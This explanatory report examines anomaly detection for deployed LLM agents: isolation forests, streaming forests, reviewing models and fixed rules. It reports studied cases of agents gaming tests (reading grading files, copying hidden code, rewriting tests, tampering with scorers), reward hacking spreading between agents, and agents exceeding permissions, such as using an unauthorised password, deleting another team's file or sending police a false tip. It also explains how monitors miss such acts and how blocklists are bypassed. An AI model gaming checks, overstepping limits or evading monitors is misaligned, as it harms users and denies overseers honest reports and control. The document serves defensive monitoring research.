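Suppose the online shop's agents only fix bugs for a month, and the operator fits an isolation forest on those sessions. An agent then gets its first database migration, which means moving the shop's order records into a new structure. The task is legitimate and the agent does it correctly, using a migration tool that no bug fix needed.

To keep the arithmetic short, six bug fixes represent the month. The forest is trained on two columns, the number of files each fix edited (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6) and the number of times it called the migration tool (always zero). The table gives the scores for a large migration and a small one, each scored separately.

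| Session | Score if fitted on the six bug fixes | Score if fitted on the bug fixes and the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Large migration (40 files, 12 tool calls) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Small migration (3 files, 12 tool calls) | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Highest-scoring bug fix | 0.58 | 0.50 beside the large migration, 0.53 beside the small one |

The forest fitted on past data can make two errors. One is a false alarm on the large migration, which occurs if the operator flags every score above 0.55. The migration's value in the file column is higher than any in the past data, so it gets the same score as the bug fix with 6 edits. With more columns, the migration would probably rank higher, because a large migration also takes longer and makes more calls than any bug fix.

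The small migration scores 0.45, the same as a bug fix that edited 3 files. Its 12 calls to the new tool don't affect the score, and 12,000 wouldn't either, because the column for that tool was all zeros in the training data and no tree splits on it. The score would be just as low if the agent had used the tool to delete the order records.

Adding a column that counts calls to unfamiliar tools would not help, because that column would also be zero in every past session. A simple rule can report the first use of any tool. Another option is to add a column that varied in past sessions, such as the number of earlier sessions that used the current session's rarest tool.

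If the operator fits the forest on a batch that includes the migration, the migration column varies, and one split on that column separates the migration from everything else. Both versions then rank first. But this advantage mostly disappears in a large batch. With 10,000 sessions and 256 in each sample, only two or three trees in 100 would contain the migration, and in the others the column would still be constant. Batches of at most 256 sessions avoid this problem, though the operator has to wait for each batch to fill before scoring it.

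### A new tool in a travel planner

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small change to a team of agents can disturb a detector. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records of normal sessions. It flags sessions it reconstructs badly. Its inputs include running times, token use, embeddings of the text the agents' language models wrote, and the number of distinct tools.

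The researchers trained the detector on harmless sessions from three agents that plan week-long trips. They then tested two changes without retraining it. In one they reworded an agent's description but kept the meaning, and in the other they gave the agents a tool for checking the weather.

| Version of the travel planner | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.850 |
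| Reworded description | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.815 |
| New weather tool | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.555 |

With the weather tool, the detector flagged 89% of harmless sessions, so its perfect recall is little evidence that it can tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. An isolation forest's scores might rise less, because path length stops changing outside the sampled range, while an autoencoder's error can keep growing. The experiment covers only two changes to one application.

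Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining the detector after a change of tools, which takes about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor. They do not report the false positive rate after retraining. The detector would also need harmless sessions that use the new tool. The researchers simulated more than 2,000 harmless sessions for each application, but an operator has none that use the new tool on the day it is added.

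### When half the tools are new

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, examines new tools in more detail, though its detectors are supervised and none is an isolation forest. The researchers trained them on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions. In many of these sessions, instructions planted in a tool's response hijack the agent. During testing, the researchers hid some tool names so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown.

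The table compares two versions of logistic regression, which scores a session by a weighted sum of its features. One version uses ten behavioural features, such as session length and response length. The other adds a count of calls to each tool.

| Share of calls to known tools | AUROC, behaviour only | AUROC, behaviour and tool counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 78% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
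| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 23% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

Tool counts improved the ranking when every tool was familiar, but worsened it when most were new. The counts have one column for each tool in the training data, so a session that uses only unknown tools becomes a row of zeros. A session that backs up a database with one new tool therefore gets the same counts as a session that deletes it with another. In this detector, the zeros also pushed every such session's score towards "attack". With all tools hidden, the false positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657.

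In an isolation forest, the effect of a zero in a tool's column depends on how many sessions use that tool. Every bug fix reads some files, so a zero in the "read file" column lies at or beyond the edge of the normal range and shortens the session's path. Most sessions have a zero for a rarely used tool, so a zero there looks normal. A session made up of new tools may therefore stand out because of the familiar tools it did not use.

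A neural network that reads the order of the calls degraded more than logistic regression. When all tools were unknown, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737. The researchers trained another version with a fifth of the tool names hidden at random, to prepare it for unknown tools. That version's AUROC fell only to 0.794, and its false positive rate never exceeded 0.070.

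New tasks reduced detection performance much less than new tools did. On 35 tasks absent from the training data, the performance of logistic regression and the neural network changed no more than expected by chance. Zavrak's metadata detector did far worse on new tasks, but the AgentDrift tasks in each field, such as banking or coding, share one set of tools. A first migration is harder than these tests because it combines a new task with a new tool.

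### Rare attacks and a second benchmark

In the same study, legitimate but unusual work makes false alarms more common. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the logistic regression with tool counts would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct one (a precision of 7.6%), despite its AUROC of 0.879. Precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were difficult to tell from attacks ("hard negatives"). A month with many first-time migrations could therefore bring more false alarms even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

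Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed close to chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent sessions, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The two benchmarks share only seven tools, but new tools cannot be the whole explanation. A detector that used only the words in each session scored 0.520 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift and 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo tasks.

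The second figure is so high partly because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of its benign ones. AgentDrift has similar giveaways, such as the text "2026", which occurs in 74% of its benign training sessions but in fewer than 5% of those with attacks. Detectors trained on either benchmark may therefore learn how its creators produced the data rather than how hijacked agents behave.

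### Moving the cutoff or refitting

The simplest response to a change is to move the cutoff and leave the detector alone, which controls the number of alerts but cannot improve how the detector ranks sessions. The October 2026 study tested this on fields of work whose tools were all absent from the training data, using 200 unlabelled sessions from each field to choose a cutoff that restored the earlier alert rate. The logistic regression's average false positive rate fell from between 0.50 and 0.72 to between 0.22 and 0.31. However, with the new cutoff, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

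Refitting an isolation forest on recent sessions can improve its scoring. Cao and colleagues describe the common procedure for continuous data, in which a fitted model scores new records as they arrive and a second program detects changes in the data and decides when to update the model. But the second program detects only that the data has changed, so it can trigger an update both when a team starts migrating databases and when a compromised agent starts copying customer records.

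The main choice is how many days of sessions to fit the forest on. Suppose the shop runs 300 sessions a day and refits its forest every night. A new kind of session then appears and makes up 60 of the 300 every day. Suppose also that the forest flags all of these new sessions until they make up at least 5% of the data it was fitted on. Real forests have no such sharp cutoff, but assuming one makes the trade-off easy to calculate.

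| Days of sessions in each refit | Days until the alarms stop | Alarms before they stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 7 | 2 | 120 |
| 30 | 8 | 480 |
| 90 | 23 | 1,380 |

If the new sessions are migrations, all of these alarms are false, and a short period is better. If they are thefts of customer records, the same figures show how long the operator has to notice before the forest scores theft as normal. The forest has no information to distinguish the two cases. Misbehaviour in only 1% of sessions would never reach the 5% limit in this example, so fast refitting mainly hides misbehaviour that is persistent and common.

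Human feedback can separate the two cases. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a monitor for deployed agents that lets users mark each alert as correct or false and is retrained on their answers. An automatic test then compares the new version with the old one to catch any loss of accuracy. This makes the monitor less likely to learn to accept theft without anyone noticing, but the users' answers are labels, so the scoring is no longer unlabelled. The test can also catch losses only on the kinds of misbehaviour it includes.

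### Forests that update continuously

Streaming forests update as sessions arrive, so the operator doesn't have to rebuild them. *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* (Tan, Ting and Liu) introduced half-space trees, whose splits are fixed before any data arrives. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (Ntroumpogiannis, Giannoulis and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. Each tree picks a column at random and splits its range in half, then repeats this inside each half down to a fixed depth. It counts how many sessions from an earlier period end in each final region. A new session that lands in a region with few earlier sessions is treated as anomalous.

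Because the splits don't depend on past sessions, these trees can split on a column that has always been zero. In the original method, every column must run from 0 to 1, so if the operator allows for up to 20 migration calls, 12 calls become 0.6. The method picks a random number in the column, such as 0.3, and sets a wide range centred on it, in this case from −1.1 to 1.7. The first split falls at the centre, 0.3. All the bug fixes are on one side, and the first migration is alone on the other, in a region with a count of zero.

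The operator has to reserve the column and guess its range before anyone uses the tool. Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues avoid the guess by changing the formula to use the smallest and largest values in the data. But a column of zeros then has a range of zero width, so the original problem returns. Another option is *xStream* (Manzoor, Lamba and Akoglu, 2018), an outlier detector built for data in which new columns appear over time.

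Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues describe a version of half-space trees in which the counts only grow. If the shop finished a long series of migrations and an agent started an unauthorised one a year later, the old counts would still make it look normal. The researchers therefore added a rule that lowers the counts of regions with no recent sessions.

A robust random cut forest, which Amazon uses in a data analytics service, keeps individual sessions in its trees, inserting each new one and deleting the oldest once a tree is full. If a new session has a value outside the known range, the tree can add a branch for it, so the first call to the migration tool can affect the score immediately. The method picks columns with wide ranges more often, so the operator has to choose units carefully.

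It scores a session by how much the session's presence changes the tree. At each branch on the session's path, it divides the number of sessions on the other side by the number on the session's own side. It takes the largest ratio from each tree and averages these over all the trees. The table shows this ratio for a tree of 256 sessions, assuming the first branch separates a group of identical new sessions from the rest.

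| Identical new sessions in the tree | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 255 |
| 2 | 127 |
| 10 | 24.6 |
| 50 | 4.1 |
| 128 | 1 |

The first migration gets a very high score and the fiftieth a low one, as an operator would want. Scores would also fall over fifty identical thefts. Keeping more sessions in each tree slows this decline but also prolongs the false alarms about new work.

### A baseline for each kind of work

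An operator could instead fit one forest on bug fixes and another on migrations. Editing 40 files would then no longer make a migration look strange, but it would still make a bug fix stand out. For a similar reason, Forrest and colleagues expected to need separate databases for different programs.

The drawback is that each forest has less data. If the shop has five agents, ten kinds of task and two language models, a separate forest for every combination would mean 100 forests. At 300 sessions a day, each would get an average of three a day, so collecting 256 sessions would take about 85 days. Rare kinds of work would take much longer, and the first migration would have no history. Until a forest had enough data, the operator would have to use a more general one, which could make the same two errors as before. Separate forests for each model may still be worthwhile, since Ma and colleagues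 found that detection was easier for some models than for others.

Separate baselines also require the operator to know which agent did what. Pogorelec cites a software company's security chief who described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it. The operator also needs a reliable source for the kind of task, such as the user's original request. If agents reported the task type themselves, a hijacked agent could call its session a migration and be compared with sessions in which large changes are normal.

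### Judging actions against the stated task

Another option is to give the detector the task. Adding columns for the task to an isolation forest would not be enough, because each split tests only one column. If bug-fixing requests and migration commands are both common, the forest may give a low anomaly score to a session that combines them, as it does to points in the ghost clusters.

A reviewing model can compare the request with the actions directly. AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for such a model, gives it the original request and the list of actions so far. The model then judges whether the newest action serves some purpose other than the user's. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports tests of AlignmentCheck with two language models that had not been trained on either benchmark for this purpose. The precision figures assume that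 2% of sessions are attacks.

| Reviewing model | AUROC, AgentDojo | Precision, AgentDojo | Precision, AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 32.0% | 5.4% |

Both models ranked AgentDojo sessions far better than the detectors trained on AgentDrift did. AlignmentCheck has no baseline to go out of date, so a first migration is not suspicious merely because it is new. But most of its alarms would still be false at this attack rate. The AgentDojo results may also be too favourable, because Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated it on that benchmark. New tools can still cause problems if their names are uninformative. Hiding all the tool names in AgentDrift lowered the AUROC with Llama from 0.856 to 0.765.

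Knowing the task helps less when an agent breaks a rule to finish it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that exceed their permissions during multi-step tasks. Three language models reviewed 600 such sessions, and by majority vote the first unauthorised action helped with the task in 97.4% of them. Because almost all the verdicts were the same, the models would often have agreed by chance. They agreed little more than that, so the study is weak evidence about the few exceptions.

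An agent might find an administrator's password and use it to finish a migration the user requested. Its actions would all serve that request, so a reviewing model that checked only whether the agent was pursuing some other goal would not flag them. The model would also need a record of what the agent was allowed to do, which many logs do not include.

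## Which harmful actions are neither rare nor easy to isolate?

Isolation forests assume that anomalies are few and different, but harmful actions can violate either part of that assumption. Many agents may do the same wrong thing, or one agent may do harm through a kind of action that every log contains. For example, an agent that finishes a requested migration with a password it was never meant to use may leave a log full of ordinary migration commands.

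### Anomalies that hide one another

In the worked example of outbound requests, the session with 50 requests scored 0.77 among sessions that made 1 to 5. Suppose two more sessions make 51 and 52 requests, perhaps because the same faulty tool made all three send customer records to an outside server. With c(8) = 3.44, the same formula for expected path length gives these results for the eight sessions.

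| Outbound requests | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.81 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 2.58 | 0.59 |
| 51 | 3.06 | 0.54 |
| 52 | 2.54 | 0.60 |

The score of the session with 50 requests falls from 0.77 to 0.59. The session with 51 requests has a slightly longer path than the ordinary session with 1 request, so the forest ranks it as more normal. An analyst who read the three highest-scoring sessions would find two of the anomalies and one harmless session.

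This is called masking. A split in the wide gap between 5 and 50 still separates the three anomalies from the ordinary sessions, but the tree needs more splits to isolate each anomaly. The session with 51 requests has a close neighbour on each side, just as the session with 3 does. If two more sessions made 53 and 54 requests, the log would contain two groups of five that mirrored each other, and each anomaly would have the same score as its ordinary counterpart.

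Zheng and colleagues prove that when a small group of anomalies lies at the edge of one feature, the forest needs a gap that grows with the square of the number of anomalies to rank the whole group above the normal records. Twice as many anomalies therefore need roughly four times the gap.

A nearest-neighbour detector can avoid this only if k, the number of neighbours it uses, is large enough. With k = 2, the session with 51 requests lies an average of 1 request from its nearest neighbours, the same as the session with 3. With k = 3, the 51-request session's third neighbour is the session with 5 requests, and its average distance rises to 16.

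### Crowding by ordinary records

Swamping also makes anomalies harder to separate, but ordinary records cause it. Among sessions with 1 to 5 requests, an anomalous session with 10 scores 0.69 and the ordinary session with 1 scores 0.53. If the log also contains ordinary sessions with 6, 7 and 8 requests, those scores become 0.64 and 0.59. The anomaly still ranks first, but a cutoff of 0.55, which previously flagged only the anomaly, now also flags the session with 1 request.

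Small samples reduce both problems, but they don't change the proportion of anomalies. If 800 of 10,000 sessions are similar anomalies, a sample of 256 contains about 20. A sample of 16 would contain only one or two, but it would have so few ordinary sessions that some would look isolated by chance. Once anomalies outnumber ordinary sessions, no sample size helps, because the ordinary sessions are then the rare ones.

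### How often agents cheat

Whether masking matters in practice depends on how common misbehaviour is. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each variant was repeated five times and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

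The last column below shows how many cheating runs a sample of 256 would contain on average if the log had the test's cheating rate.

| Model | Cheating rate | Cheating runs in a sample of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 161 |

An isolation forest might detect cheating at the first two rates. At the last rate, cheating would be normal behaviour, so an honest run would be more likely to stand out.

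The table is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, masking affects only anomalies that are close together, and cheats in 25 different scenarios do not all look alike. Second, the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which much ordinary work may not, and alerts were far rarer when OpenAI monitored its own coding sessions.

Harmful actions can also appear rare because audits haven't looked closely enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 sessions in which 22 models attempted cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1% of their successful sessions involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful sessions.

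In the same study, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but the remaining cheats shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test system. A forest fitted before this shift would have had fewer examples of probing in its training data.

Agents can also copy one another, which produces the groups of similar actions that cause masking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

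In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The first cheat might be rare enough to score highly, but copies of it would soon lower one another's scores. Refitting the forest on recent sessions would make the copied cheat look normal even sooner. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one.

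### Odd records between two normal groups

Even a single anomaly can be hard to isolate if it lies between two kinds of normal work. Suppose the shop's bug-fix sessions make 1 to 5 outbound requests and its stock-update sessions make 13 to 17. A session that makes 9 is four requests away from the nearest ordinary session, while neighbouring sessions within each group differ by only one.

The formula gives the session with 9 requests an expected path length of 3.27. The ordinary sessions with 1 and 17 requests have 3.19, so the forest ranks both as more anomalous. If the 9-request session had made 21 requests instead, it would still have been four requests from its nearest neighbour, but its path length would have been 2.35 and it would have ranked first. The session in the middle is harder to isolate because it needs a split on both sides.

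Zheng and colleagues show that this disadvantage grows with the amount of normal data. The gap that a central anomaly needs on each side rises with the square root of the number of normal records and the square root of how unevenly they are spaced. For two groups of 128 evenly spaced sessions, the formula gives a required gap of about 17 times the usual spacing. But in one evenly spaced group, a session at the edge ranks first as soon as its gap is wider than the others.

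For a nearest-neighbour detector, the required gap depends on k and the spacing of the records, but not on their number. With k = 2, the detector would rank the session with 9 requests first. Small samples also help the forest, because they limit the number of normal records in each tree. These results cover only one feature, and a record with a central value in one feature may have an extreme value in another.

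Work that mixes two legitimate tasks could also fall between the normal patterns for each, so a high score there would not prove misconduct. But an agent that copies more records than a bug fix sends and fewer than a stock update sends could escape notice without trying to. An agent that deliberately imitated normal behaviour would be even harder to detect.

### Harm in an ordinary form

Some harmful actions have no unusual value in any column that an operator is likely to record. Several recent cases show how this can happen. Nobody ran an isolation forest on them, so the likely scores discussed below are inferred from how the method works.

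Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded the system calls and network traffic of agents working on 77 benchmark tasks. They ran each task three times with each of three language models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers then read reports on those runs to see how the agents had succeeded.

In six of the 88 combinations, the agent read the test files used to grade the task in at least one run. In one case, it read them before writing its solution to a task about a financial report. In two combinations, an agent ran the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the answer. The test results alone would not have revealed either behaviour.

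Reading the tests adds one or two file reads to a session that may already contain dozens. Coding agents also read tests legitimately, so the tool's name and the number of reads would look normal. The file's path would reveal the action, but a forest could use it only if a column counted reads from the folder of grading files. An operator who knew to add that column could block the folder instead.

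The false police tip is harder to express as a number. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the police.

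According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

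A log would show the agent opening a page, filling in a form with three sentences and submitting it. Other sessions in the same test probably submitted forms too, since the instructions allowed it. A column for unfamiliar websites would not set this session apart, because the task sent the agent to random pages and most sites would have been new. An embedding might show that the text concerned a killing, but random pages cover so many subjects that many other sessions would also have unusual ones.

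The tip was harmful because it was false and went to the police. A detector would have to compare the tip with the page, and take into account that a language model had not witnessed anything, to recognise this from the log. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal.

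Other cases might leave a more unusual trace. Bühler and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site to get a link its browser tool could cite. They also tested a malicious script that changed the settings of Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so that the agent might later send its code to an attacker's server. Faisal describes an agent in Gray Swan's tests that had to free space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

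| Action | Likely trace in the log | Feature that might be extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the grading tests | one or two more file reads | none, unless a column covers the grading folder |
| Sending a false tip | one submitted form | none in the usual metadata |
| Uploading data to a public site | one outside connection | how rarely earlier sessions contacted that site |
| Changing where Git can send code | one change to a settings file | number of Git destinations, if recorded |
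| Deleting another team's file | one deletion during a clean-up | amount deleted, if most clean-ups remove less |

An isolation forest is most likely to flag the upload, if other sessions rarely use such sites. In another OpenAI case that Bühler and colleagues cite, a fault prevented several agents from reading one another's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. If the same fault affected many teams, such uploads could become common and mask one another.

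Fixed rules also have trouble with the Git change. Bühler and colleagues' rules covered secrets, changes outside the agent's workspace, untrusted programs and unapproved connections. They detected 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the Git settings. The change stayed inside the permitted workspace, and no code left the machine during the run. Some tasks legitimately include adding a Git destination, so the researchers suggest a special rule for tasks that have no reason to.

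### Comparing one group of agents with another

An action can be common in the whole log and still be peculiar to one model. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to find misbehaviour without labels. The tool, released in April 2026, looks for actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or the same model under different conditions.

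The tool works in five steps.

1. A language model summarises each tool call and leaves out details of the particular project.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding.
3. The tool places the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. It measures how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
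5. A person reads examples from the areas where one group is most overrepresented and decides whether anything is wrong.

The subtraction in the fourth step distinguishes the method from an isolation forest. Suppose four models each perform the same number of actions, and looking up a hidden solution accounts for 20% of one model's actions and 1% of each of the others'. These lookups make up 5.75% of the whole log, so they would not look rare. But the difference between the first model and the others is 19 percentage points, so the lookups would stand out on the map. A download that occurs once in 10,000 actions for every model would have a difference of zero.

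Hodoscope's main discovery was a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's Git history still contained the original code. Hodoscope showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, used the history unusually often, and examples showed that it was copying the missing code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

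Hodoscope also rediscovered two known problems. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, a model called iQuest looked up the Git history, which contained future fixes, in 79 of its 4,006 actions. On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating, GPT-5 rewrote tests and added special cases to its code. The researchers found that pattern by comparing its actions there with those on solvable tasks.

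When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review an action that used the Git trick, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it the report that described the trick.

The table shows how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed cheat, as a measure of the effort saved. The figures are averages over ten repetitions. The method in the third row chooses actions far from those already read, regardless of how common they are.

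| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance from actions already read | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a cheat 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading, but comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, a version that used density without the comparison did almost as well.

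Of the four methods, the one in the third row is most like a search for outliers, because isolated actions tend to lie far from everything already read. On average it was slower than random reading in all three tests, though its results varied widely between repetitions. The tests did not use an isolation forest, but this result fits the expectation that common cheats are hard to find by looking for isolated records. On Commit0, random reading reached a cheat after six actions, which suggests roughly one in six of the model's actions exploited the history.

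These counts understate the work because the researchers measured them within the group they already knew to contain the cheating. An operator would have to read examples from every group. The tool only produces candidates for review, and a person still has to judge each one because many differences between models are harmless matters of style.

The method also needs a comparison group that behaves differently. On Commit0, the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points after the fix, so they had probably benefited from the history too, but only MiniMax-M2.5's use of it stood out on the map. If all the models had used it equally, the map would have shown no difference. In Kouremetis's audit, all but one of the 22 models cheated when not instructed against it, so comparison models may often share the behaviour being looked for.

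Among the cases above, this approach would best suit the one in which agents read the grading tests. That happened in six of the 27 combinations that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in none of the 61 that used the other two models. The approach would not suit the false police tip, because a single action barely changes how often a model does anything.

A shop that runs all its agents on one model could instead compare periods or kinds of task. The first month of database migrations would then stand out too, and a person would have to recognise it as legitimate. An operator could make a cruder comparison by fitting an isolation forest on one model's sessions and scoring another's. But if the first model never read the grading tests, a column counting those reads would be useless, as the migration column was for the shop's first migration.

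## What should be done with the scores?

An isolation forest only ranks sessions. The operator has to decide how far down the ranking to read and what to do about the sessions near the top.

### Setting the cutoff

Most software turns scores into alarms with a cutoff. In scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the operator can set the cutoff through a parameter called contamination, the presumed share of outliers in the data. At a contamination of 0.01, the program flags 1% of the training sessions, which is 1,000 in a log of 100,000, regardless of what the agents did. If no session is harmful, all 1,000 flags are false, and if 5,000 are harmful, at least 4,000 of them go unflagged.

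The default setting, "auto", flags every session that scores above 0.5. The number of flags can then vary, but still has no fixed relation to harm. In the earlier example of six sessions that made 1 to 6 requests, the sessions with 1 and 6 requests scored 0.58, so "auto" would flag a third of a log in which nothing was wrong. Before version 0.22 the default was 0.1, so a forest with standard settings flagged a tenth of its training data.

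Operators seldom know the true share of anomalies. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, write that there are no good methods for estimating it, and propose one that combines the scores of several detectors to produce a probability distribution for the share. On 22 datasets, cutoffs based on the mean of that distribution worked better than several alternatives. But the method estimates how many records look anomalous, so it would count a harmless first migration and leave out an edited test that looks like any other edit.

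A simpler choice is to base the contamination setting on how many sessions the team has time to review. A team that can read 50 of 100,000 sessions a day would set it to 0.0005. This makes the workload predictable, but it doesn't reveal how many sessions are harmful.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and that a forest has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. No forest in the tests on agents achieved a false positive rate that low.

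| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,007 | 98,993 | 100,000 |

Only 7 of the 1,007 alarms are for harmful sessions, a precision of 0.7%. Even catching all ten harmful sessions (perfect recall) would raise precision to just 1%.

For half the alarms to be right, there could be only as many false alarms as true ones. With recall r and base rate b, the false positive rate would have to be

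f = r × b / (1 − b)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.007%, which allows one false alarm for about every 14,000 harmless sessions. The lowest false positive rate in the agent tests, on the tampered screens, was 4.7%, more than 600 times that limit. A higher cutoff would reduce the false alarms but would also lose some of the seven true ones.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false positive rate limits a detector of computer network break-ins far more than its recall does. He imagined a site that records a million events a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten events. With a recall of 70% and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 58% of alarms would be right. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be right, even with perfect recall.

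Even a precision of one half may be too low. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the later journal version, Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm that was wrong half the time.

The calculation is less discouraging when one cause produces many harmful sessions, because the operator may need to find only one of them. If a hijacked agent misbehaved in 50 sessions and the forest had a 10% chance of catching each one, it would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. This assumes the catches are independent. If the 50 sessions were nearly identical, masking could lower all their scores together.

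### Rules for acts the operator can name

A fixed rule works better than an isolation forest for any act the operator can describe in advance. It can also run before a tool call and block it. A rule against opening `production.env` stops the agent from reading the shop's passwords, whereas a forest that scores finished sessions can at best flag the session afterwards.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on confining agents. One of them tested a system that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. A strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, provided nobody had compromised the checking system itself.

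Lists of forbidden commands are much easier to get around. In another study that Rashidi covers, a language model proposed ways past 1,709 such lists from GitHub, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment to confirm that they worked. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. For example, a list that forbids the `rm` command may not stop a short Python script that deletes the same files.

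An allowlist names what an agent may do and forbids everything else. It is harder to bypass but also blocks legitimate work. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) tested one such policy system, Progent, which blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of harmless sessions finish. In some tasks the user wanted to email a certain address, and in others an attacker wanted the agent to email it. The list could only permit the address in both cases or forbid it in both.

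An operator who uses an isolation forest should also run fixed rules, because a rule can catch a known forbidden act even when the act is neither rare nor unusual in form. Google uses both methods for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists rules that detect particular acts, such as searching for cloud credentials or running a program that hides data inside ordinary-looking files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the company's anomaly detection works alongside these rules.

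### Feeding analysts' verdicts back into the forest

An analyst who reads the top-ranked records produces labels as a by-product. In *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, Das, Wong and colleagues proposed using each label immediately. The analyst marks the highest-ranked record as a real anomaly or as normal, and the program updates the ranking before presenting the next record.

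Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, adapted this to isolation forests. A node is any point in a tree where records split or end up. In an ordinary forest, each node on a record's path lowers its score by the same amount, but their version gives each node its own weight. A record's score is w · z, where w lists the weights of all the nodes, and z has a 1 for each node the record passes through and a 0 for every other node.

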